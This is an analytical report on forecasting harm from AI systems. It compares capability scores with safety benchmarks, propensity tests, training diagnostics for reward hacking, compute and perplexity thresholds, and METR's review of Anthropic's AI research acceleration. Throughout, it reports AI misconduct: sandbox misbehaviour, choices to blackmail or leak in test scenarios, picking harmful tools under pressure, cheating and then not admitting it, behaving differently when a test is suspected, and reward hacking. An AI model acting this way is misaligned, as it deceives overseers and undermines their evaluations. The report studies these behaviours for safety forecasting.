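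The models' skills improved, so weaker skills can't explain the fall. Changes in training are the obvious explanation. But after the summer's incidents Anthropic had strong reason to train against this particular behaviour, and a measure that developers are working to reduce may fall faster than misconduct in general.

The 3.1% figure is also not a forecast for ordinary use, because in most of these scenarios the model had to break out or fail, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. Mythos 5's rate of 39% is about 18,000 times the rate of incidents in Anthropic's scan of transcripts. The two rates involve different models and different conduct, but much of the gap must come from differences in how often an agent has both an opportunity for misconduct and a reason to take it.

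### Correlating safety tests with general capability

Five models from one developer aren't enough to establish how capability and conduct are related in general. A standard way to study this across many models comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and variance. They then used each model's score on the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as its capability score.

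Each safety test's Spearman correlation with capability compares how safety and capability rank the models. It is negative when more capable models tend to be less safe. MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. That is higher than the capability benchmarks' average correlation with one another, 0.68, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test.

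Ren and colleagues wanted to stop developers from presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. A forecaster can use their method, which correlates safety test scores with a general capability score, to decide which measures to collect. If a safety test ranks models almost exactly as the general score does, running it adds little information. If the correlation is low, the test may measure something new, or its scores may be mostly noise. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess beforehand which tests would have a low correlation.

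Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and chatbots' answers are quite different from agents' conduct. A more relevant audit is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), in which Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. To measure general capability, the researchers averaged the results of two knowledge tests.

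Across 18 models, the correlation between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was 0.02. With only the first seven models, it was −0.64, so models that were better at recognising harmless records tended to be less safe. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, and a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, about as often as would be expected from two unrelated rankings. A forecaster with records for only seven models could easily base a forecast on a chance correlation.

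The link between capability and misconduct also weakened as the panel of models grew. In one test, models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and good conduct was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. After 19 newer models were added, the correlation was −0.16 across all 40 and 0.07 among the new models alone. The interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so the relationship may not have changed, but it is too unstable to support a forecast.

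General capability scores predicted agents' success at customer-service tasks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60, but predicted misconduct poorly.

Knowing who built a model helped more. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in the models' ranks on the blackmail test and 57% on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The share of decisions that ended in blackmail or a leak ranged from 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 85% for Mistral-Large. The estimates of developer differences are rough because they come from a few models per developer, but they suggest that a forecast of misconduct should at least include whose models people are using.

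AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own hacking tests. Every model it analysed tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not try more often. AISI thinks the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. This finding is compatible with the 2022 expectation that reward hacking would grow, because that expectation applied only if developers took no countermeasures. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the damage could increase as models find more harmful methods that are harder to detect.

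### Measuring propensity directly

If capability is a poor guide to conduct, forecasters need to measure an agent's propensity to misbehave. Most tests don't separate propensity from capability, because an agent that fails at a harmful task can look the same as one that declined to do it. AgentHarm, for example, counts a failed attempt as safe.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's propensity for misconduct from its capability by giving it the capability. In each scenario, an agent has a task and two simulated tools that can both complete it. One tool is safe, while the other breaks a rule and comes with a warning about the consequences of using it. The safe tool keeps returning errors while the researchers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Since the agent could use either tool, its choice doesn't depend on skill.

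How often models chose the harmful tool varied greatly with the circumstances. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79.0% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the tool and the warnings were otherwise identical. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to choose harmful tools.

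A model therefore doesn't have one propensity that a forecaster can look up. The forecaster needs the propensity in each kind of situation and how common each kind is:

average propensity = sum over situations of (share of situations × propensity in that situation)

The weighted average of o4-mini's two rates is about 20% if 10% of risky tools in real use have harmless-sounding names, and about 55% if 90% do. Both figures are far too high as estimates for real use, because the benchmark always blocks the safe route. Nobody publishes figures on how often agents encounter each kind of situation at work, and without them even a perfect test of propensity doesn't give a harm rate.

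A single safety score can also hide differences between kinds of misconduct. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined how 81 AI models responded to 398 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. A statistical model with a single scale predicted the responses clearly worse than one with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. This suggests that the responses don't reflect one general tendency to refuse. Two AI models with the same total score could differ a lot on direct requests, so the total would be a poor basis for forecasting any one kind of misconduct.

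A benchmark's scoring method can also mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that a program labelling every record in R-Judge "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

### Models that suspect a test

All these measures depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

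The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misconduct when it does, and r₀ its rate when it doesn't:

measured rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so r₁ is zero. If it suspected a test in half of the sandbox scenarios, the measured 3.1% implies a rate of 6.2% in the other half. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 39%, Mythos 5.2 would have to have suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios.

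The calculation assumes that suspicion removes all misconduct and that Mythos 5 was never suspicious. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, but a forecaster can't rule that out without knowing how often Mythos 5.2 was suspicious in these scenarios.

Suspicion could also bias the measured rate upwards, since a model that treats its situation as fake might break rules it would otherwise follow. All six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench increased harmful choices, and one of them involves the model's awareness of being evaluated. A forecaster therefore can't correct for suspicion just by raising every measured rate.

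It's also hard to know how often a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers mostly rely on what it writes while reasoning, and AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A model could presumably suspect a test without writing that down either. The problem may be getting worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

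Transcripts of real work largely avoid this problem, but they require a very large sample. At the incident rate in Anthropic's scan, a developer would need about 750,000 transcripts in which the AI had internet access to estimate the rate to within about 50%. The developer would also have to find the incidents in those transcripts. AISI treats its own counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some.

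### Predicting reward hacking from training

Forecasters may be able to get earlier warning from the training process. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If an attempt succeeds through a loophole, the model becomes more likely to use that loophole again.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of reward hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit a loophole. The obvious indicator of propensity, a model's rate of hacking before training, did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%, and the same starting model could reach it at very different steps depending on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task.

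For each task, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it correctly, exploits the loophole or does something else. At each step, it draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from real training runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onset dates.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs with a small model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight training set-ups with a model nearly seven times as large. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, because identical set-ups can produce different results. The simulator also ranked the set-ups by risk fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85, although eight set-ups is a small sample. When they used it to choose the order of the tasks, training lasted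 almost twice as long before hacking took over.

This is a forecast because the simulator had seen no training from the set-ups it predicted. It covered two known loopholes, one pool of programming tasks and models far smaller than those behind the 2026 incidents. A forecaster couldn't use the simulator for a loophole that nobody has identified.

Other diagnostics give a warning during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score based on repeatedly probing the model for signs that it has learned to exploit its reward. Averaged over several runs, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and reward hacking reached a sustained 25% at about step 164, so a developer would have had about 40 steps to intervene. But the 0.35 threshold is based on past runs and might give more or less warning in a new one.

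Abahana and colleagues predicted reward hacking from measures such as how much a model's outputs vary and how far the model has drifted from its starting point, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. The prediction had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time it would give a case that led to hacking a higher risk than one that didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all evidence of early warning from a model's internals is retrospective, because researchers find the warning sign after training and then look for it in earlier saved versions.

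Deng and colleagues cite evidence that reward hacking in training may lead to harmful actions after deployment. If that link is strong, developers could use training diagnostics to forecast misconduct before deploying a model. To turn that forecast into a harm rate, forecasters would have to record the diagnostics for many models and count the incidents each model causes per task. Outside forecasters can't do either without the developers' data.

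## General measures used as risk triggers

Lawmakers and AI companies often have to decide which models need extra precautions before anyone knows how much harm the models will cause. Many use a general measure as a trigger, so that a developer takes on extra duties once its model crosses a set value. Such a trigger implies a rough forecast that models above that value are much more likely to cause serious harm than models below it.

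### Training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the classification to models below the threshold.

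California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

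Compute is attractive as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

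Training compute is many causal steps removed from harm, and its link to harm weakens whenever developers learn to get more capability from the same number of operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is quoted in the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

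backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore did not simply move the work to a stage it left out of the count. A reply to that post adds that the word "most" leaves open whether the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, California's threshold covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses some only slightly behind them.

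According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that relying on the threshold alone left an important case, the Hugging Face break-in, outside the rules. He acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so this case is weaker evidence than the figures for its own models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in just over two years. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep covering models with that capability.

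### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so unlike compute it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token before processing it, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. A lower value means better predictions.

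*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

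In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not go past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

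Perplexity has stayed useful for longer than most benchmarks. Developers have used it from GPT-2 to the present, while most benchmarks saturated within a few years. But someone forecasting harm could use it only to predict that new capabilities were coming, and would need other evidence to tell whether they would affect computer intrusions, biology or neither. Pachocki, for example, expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

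Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki lists this among its weaknesses, and Kaplan's main objection is that it leaves out too much for a limit on perplexity to work. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used to compare the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
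|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same perplexity but differ by up to 22 points on the index, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which is more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index with hardly any difference in perplexity.

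Such a limit could also make models more dangerous. Kaplan argues that developers who couldn't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score. The training experiments on reward hacking give some support to this concern. Kaplan also notes that Anthropic's automated misalignment score (lower is better) falls as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He acknowledges that larger models are more aware of being tested, which complicates this comparison.

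Comparing companies is harder still, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose the −ln p terms for a passage sum to 900. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If another company's software splits it into 900 tokens, an equally good model gets 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies also use different test texts. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that even OpenAI's series may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

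Kaplan would combine capability indices measured after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and external auditors inside the companies. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic already uses a capability index as part of a risk trigger. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because each model could then help build the next one sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

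Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview looks for such a speed-up in the company's models. It plots their scores on its index by release date, keeping only the models that set a new high. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

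Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table shows the lowest and highest results.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The same scores therefore put Anthropic either just below a doubling or far above it. The earlier slopes are nearly equal, so the difference comes from the later ones, which cover very little time. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, the second line would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1. Because the ratio depends so much on the announcement date, it can't support a precise threshold.

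The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to place it accurately. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks and found wide error bars. Many of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back near the old trend. Its system card puts it 1.0 point above a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead at the earlier pace. This is consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-time jump. But nine days was far too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

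### Why the slope can't identify its cause

Anthropic concluded that people, not AI, had caused the jump. It could not have determined this from the slope, because several causes can produce the same slope. In this invented example, each column shows how many points per year one source adds to the index.

| | More compute | People's research | AI's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
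| Much larger training runs | 23 | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| A human discovery | 8 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| AI speeds up research | 8 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Compute grows more slowly, but AI helps | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |

The second, third and fourth rows all give a ratio of 2, but only the fourth involves the feedback loop that worries Anthropic. Their forecasts also differ, because a discovery may raise scores once, whereas AI that speeds up research may keep making scores rise faster.

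As the last row shows, the slope can stay constant even when AI is speeding up progress, if something else is slowing it down at the same time. This is a problem for Anthropic, which uses the test to rule out acceleration by AI when progress has not sped up. A constant slope is reassuring only if the developer also checks that compute and human research have kept growing as before.

To find the cause of the jump, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. They said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. These interviews are the most direct evidence Anthropic offers, but the company acknowledges that they are also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Anthropic also followed up several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed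 or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

The measurement is also delayed, because an AI contribution shows up in the slope only after the developer has used it to build the next model. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, while the policy concerns what Mythos Preview might do for later ones.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

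METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, has reviewed Anthropic's case several times. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it did not think the report had established this. It gave little weight to a staff survey because the survey was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

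By August the speed-up was close to the threshold. Anthropic's public report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. METR also read a private version with a central estimate just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

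METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The dispute arises partly from using a threshold at all, because 1.97 and 2.03 fall on opposite sides of the threshold and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to distinguish them.

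### The November 2026 assessment

METR then examined the question with much more data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

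Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is based on one way of doing the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices.

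The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's later estimate was higher, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes to METR's data on newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who had only the public scores could reasonably have seen one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

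METR also used the internal data to narrow down the cause of the speed-up. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, which corresponds to the second row in the example above. It found it harder to separate the contribution of human research from that of AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

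If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added 0.8 times the earlier pace. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier pace for AI alone to have added the full earlier pace. A total of 2.25 is well within METR's range, so its estimates don't show whether AI has doubled the pace. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless thinks the report and Anthropic's policy imply that the company has crossed the threshold.

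Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the missing material. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean almost nobody can examine the basis for the 80% guess.

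The index may be wrong in either direction. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### Surveys, task tests and code

More specific indicators directly measure whether AI helps with research. Anthropic's task tests were among the first, and they stopped being useful once models passed them. Three of the tasks have a score equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview beat that score on two of them. Yet Anthropic found in daily use that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In one case, the model ran about 160 more experiments after optimising a program. It mostly reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance, which a test scored on the best result would reward.

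A private test by an outside group was more informative. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. But the project had a clear goal and quick feedback, which many research problems lack.

Staff surveys cover real work but depend on people's impressions. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the average estimate for the strongest internal model was about 12 times, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

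An earlier trial is a good reason for such caution. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) recounts METR's 2025 finding that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but couldn't get reliable results, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Counts of code don't rely on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). This conclusion assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase in code is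 less than a threefold increase in useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity needs converting into a pace of progress, because research also takes computing power. A simple version of the link is

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in researchers' output)^ε

where ε says how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the 4-fold gain it observed, or about 40-fold, which implies an ε of about 0.19. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a 4-fold gain would already raise the pace by about 1.75 times, which implies about 0.40.

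| Staff's estimate of their productivity | Pace of progress if ε is 0.19 | Pace of progress if ε is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 6 times (Mythos 5) | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 12 times (October 2026) | 1.6 | 2.7 |

METR's judgement implies that AI has raised the pace by about 1.8 times, which lies between the two figures in the last row. The surveys are therefore compatible with the index, but they would also have been compatible with a much smaller or larger effect. The surveys are mainly useful as an early sign, because employees can report that a new model helps them months before that help produces a better model.

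For a forecaster who starts from a general capability score, the pace of progress matters more than its cause, at least for the next year. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and, as in the earlier invented example, a harm doubles with every 10 points. At the old pace, the harm would grow 2.8-fold in a year. At 1.9 times that pace it would grow 7-fold, and across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times it would grow between 3-fold and 20-fold. Beyond a year the cause matters too, because a speed-up may fade if it comes from a single discovery but may grow if it comes from AI.

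## Combining general and specific indicators

A forecast can combine a general capability score with specific indicators. Psychologists and economists have compared broad and narrow predictors for decades, with far more data than anyone has on harm from AI.

### General and specific abilities at work

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as general mental ability, or g, which is much like a general capability score for an AI model. Employers want to know whether they can predict job performance better by adding scores for verbal, spatial or numerical skill than by using g alone.

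In "Predicting job performance: Not much more than g" (1994), Ree, Earles and Teachout studied military personnel, using the same set of entrance tests to measure both g and specific abilities. The specific abilities added very little to predictions based on g. In a related study of about 78,000 Air Force recruits in 89 technical schools, adding them raised R², the share of variance explained, by about 0.022 on average. Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, argues that such results led psychologists to abandon research on specific abilities too early.

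Kell and Lang (2017), in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, object that these studies enter g into the regression first, which assigns g all the predictive power that it shares with the specific abilities. In a meta-analysis of a German intelligence test, g explained 19% of the variance in job performance and specific abilities added 4.4 percentage points. A method that gives neither priority ranked verbal comprehension above g.

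This dispute matters little for forecasting, because the two kinds of predictor together explain 23.4% of the variance whichever one the analyst enters first, and the prediction for each applicant is the same. How much of that variance is credited to each predictor matters to an employer who can give only one test or wants to know which skill to train.

A more serious objection comes from Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*. They point out that earlier studies mostly measured the specific abilities that are most like g, which left little for those abilities to add. For two predictors, the gain from adding the specific one is

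gain in R² = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the general predictor's correlation with the outcome, r₂ is the specific predictor's, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.4. If r₁₂ is 0.85, which is the correlation Nye and colleagues give for g and quantitative knowledge, the gain is 0.002. At 0.53, their figure for g and visual processing, it is 0.025, and at 0.2 it would be 0.094.

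Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between AI benchmarks in different categories. At that correlation, adding a specific indicator would give a gain of only 0.007. The correlation is probably lower among models released close together, so a specific indicator would probably add more for those models.

When Nye and colleagues combined studies of a wider range of abilities, specific abilities raised R² by 0.16 for performance of job tasks and by 0.33 for performance in training. These gains are many times larger than the Air Force figure and may be overestimates. The correlations came from different sets of studies, and g had a negative weight in the regression, which often happens when predictors overlap heavily. Ridge regression, which limits extreme weights, brought g's weight back to nearly zero.

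### Matching the predictor to the outcome

Personality psychologists have had a similar argument. Ones and Viswesvaran argued in 1996 that broad traits such as conscientiousness best predict overall job performance, because overall performance is also broad. Paunonen and Ashton found in 2001 that narrower traits often predicted particular behaviours better than broad ones did, since averaging narrow traits into a broad one discards useful detail. Both can be right if the best predictor is about as broad as the outcome.

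*Commenting on the "Great Debate"* (2019), which reviews several papers on mental abilities, reaches that conclusion. In one analysis of 219 German students, general ability best predicted overall school performance, while verbal reasoning best predicted English grades. But a second analysis of the same students adjusted for general ability and found that verbal reasoning no longer predicted English grades. Nye and colleagues also found that specific abilities predicted performance no better in jobs that required them than in other jobs, though they could test this for only five abilities. The evidence that matching abilities to outcomes improves prediction is therefore weaker than intuition suggests.

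### Equal weights

A forecaster with little data may do better to weight all the indicators equally than to estimate a weight for each. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that putting predictors on the same scale, reversing any that are negatively related to the outcome, and adding them up often works about as well as regression. Equal weights avoid the noise that affects regression weights estimated from a small sample.

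Equal weights can make predictions worse when one predictor is much better than the other. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that in some settings, a second predictor that helps when regression sets the weights adds nothing, or even makes predictions worse, when both get equal weight. Suppose two uncorrelated indicators have correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 with a harm. The best weights give a combined correlation of 0.51, but equal weights give 0.42, which is worse than using the first indicator alone. A forecaster should leave out weak indicators before weighting the rest equally.

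### Inflation and its components

Economists face a similar problem when they forecast inflation, which is a weighted average of price changes for food, energy, services and other items. They can extrapolate total inflation, or forecast each component and add up the results. In *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, Hendry and Hubrich (2006) tried a third method, which puts past values of the components into a model of the total.

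If a forecaster knew the true relationships, the third method would do at least as well as extrapolating the total from its own past, because the forecaster could ignore any component that didn't help. But forecasters have to estimate those relationships, and each extra component adds estimation error.

Hendry and Hubrich tested the methods on monthly euro-area data from 1992 to 2001, with five components. One month ahead, a model with a selection of the components was the most accurate by a small margin, but a model with all five was no more accurate than one using only the total. Twelve months ahead, the simplest model of the total was the most accurate. The weights of the components and the correlations between them changed over the period, which made a detailed model less reliable. Related work found that unexpected shocks pushed several components in the same direction, so errors in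 the separate forecasts didn't cancel out.

With US records starting in 1990, the components helped only with forecasts one month ahead, but with longer records starting in 1980, they also helped twelve months ahead. The samples were too small for useful significance tests, so some of these differences may be chance. In later work on US inflation, *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2011) again favoured adding components to a model of the total over summing separate forecasts. For computer intrusions, the equivalent would be to put attempts and success rates into one model of damaging intrusions instead of forecasting each factor and multiplying.

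### What carries over to harm from AI

The advice on sample size applies most clearly to AI, where data are much scarcer. Air Force researchers had data on tens of thousands of recruits, while someone forecasting AI-assisted intrusions has only a few years of records. Five yearly totals are too few to fit a regression on ten specific indicators, so the forecaster has to get most of the weights from sources other than data on that harm.

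*Commenting on the "Great Debate"* notes that many studies measure each specific ability with three or fewer tests, so part of g's advantage may come from less noisy measurement. A general capability score is likewise less noisy than an indicator based on ten runs of one simulated attack.

It's less clear that a finding about differences between people applies to changes over time. The studies of g (general cognitive ability) compare people doing the same jobs, while a forecaster of harm compares one year with the next. Even among workers, correlations between ability and performance were 0.11 lower in studies that followed people over time. Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, whereas workers don't face an opponent who adapts to make them fail.

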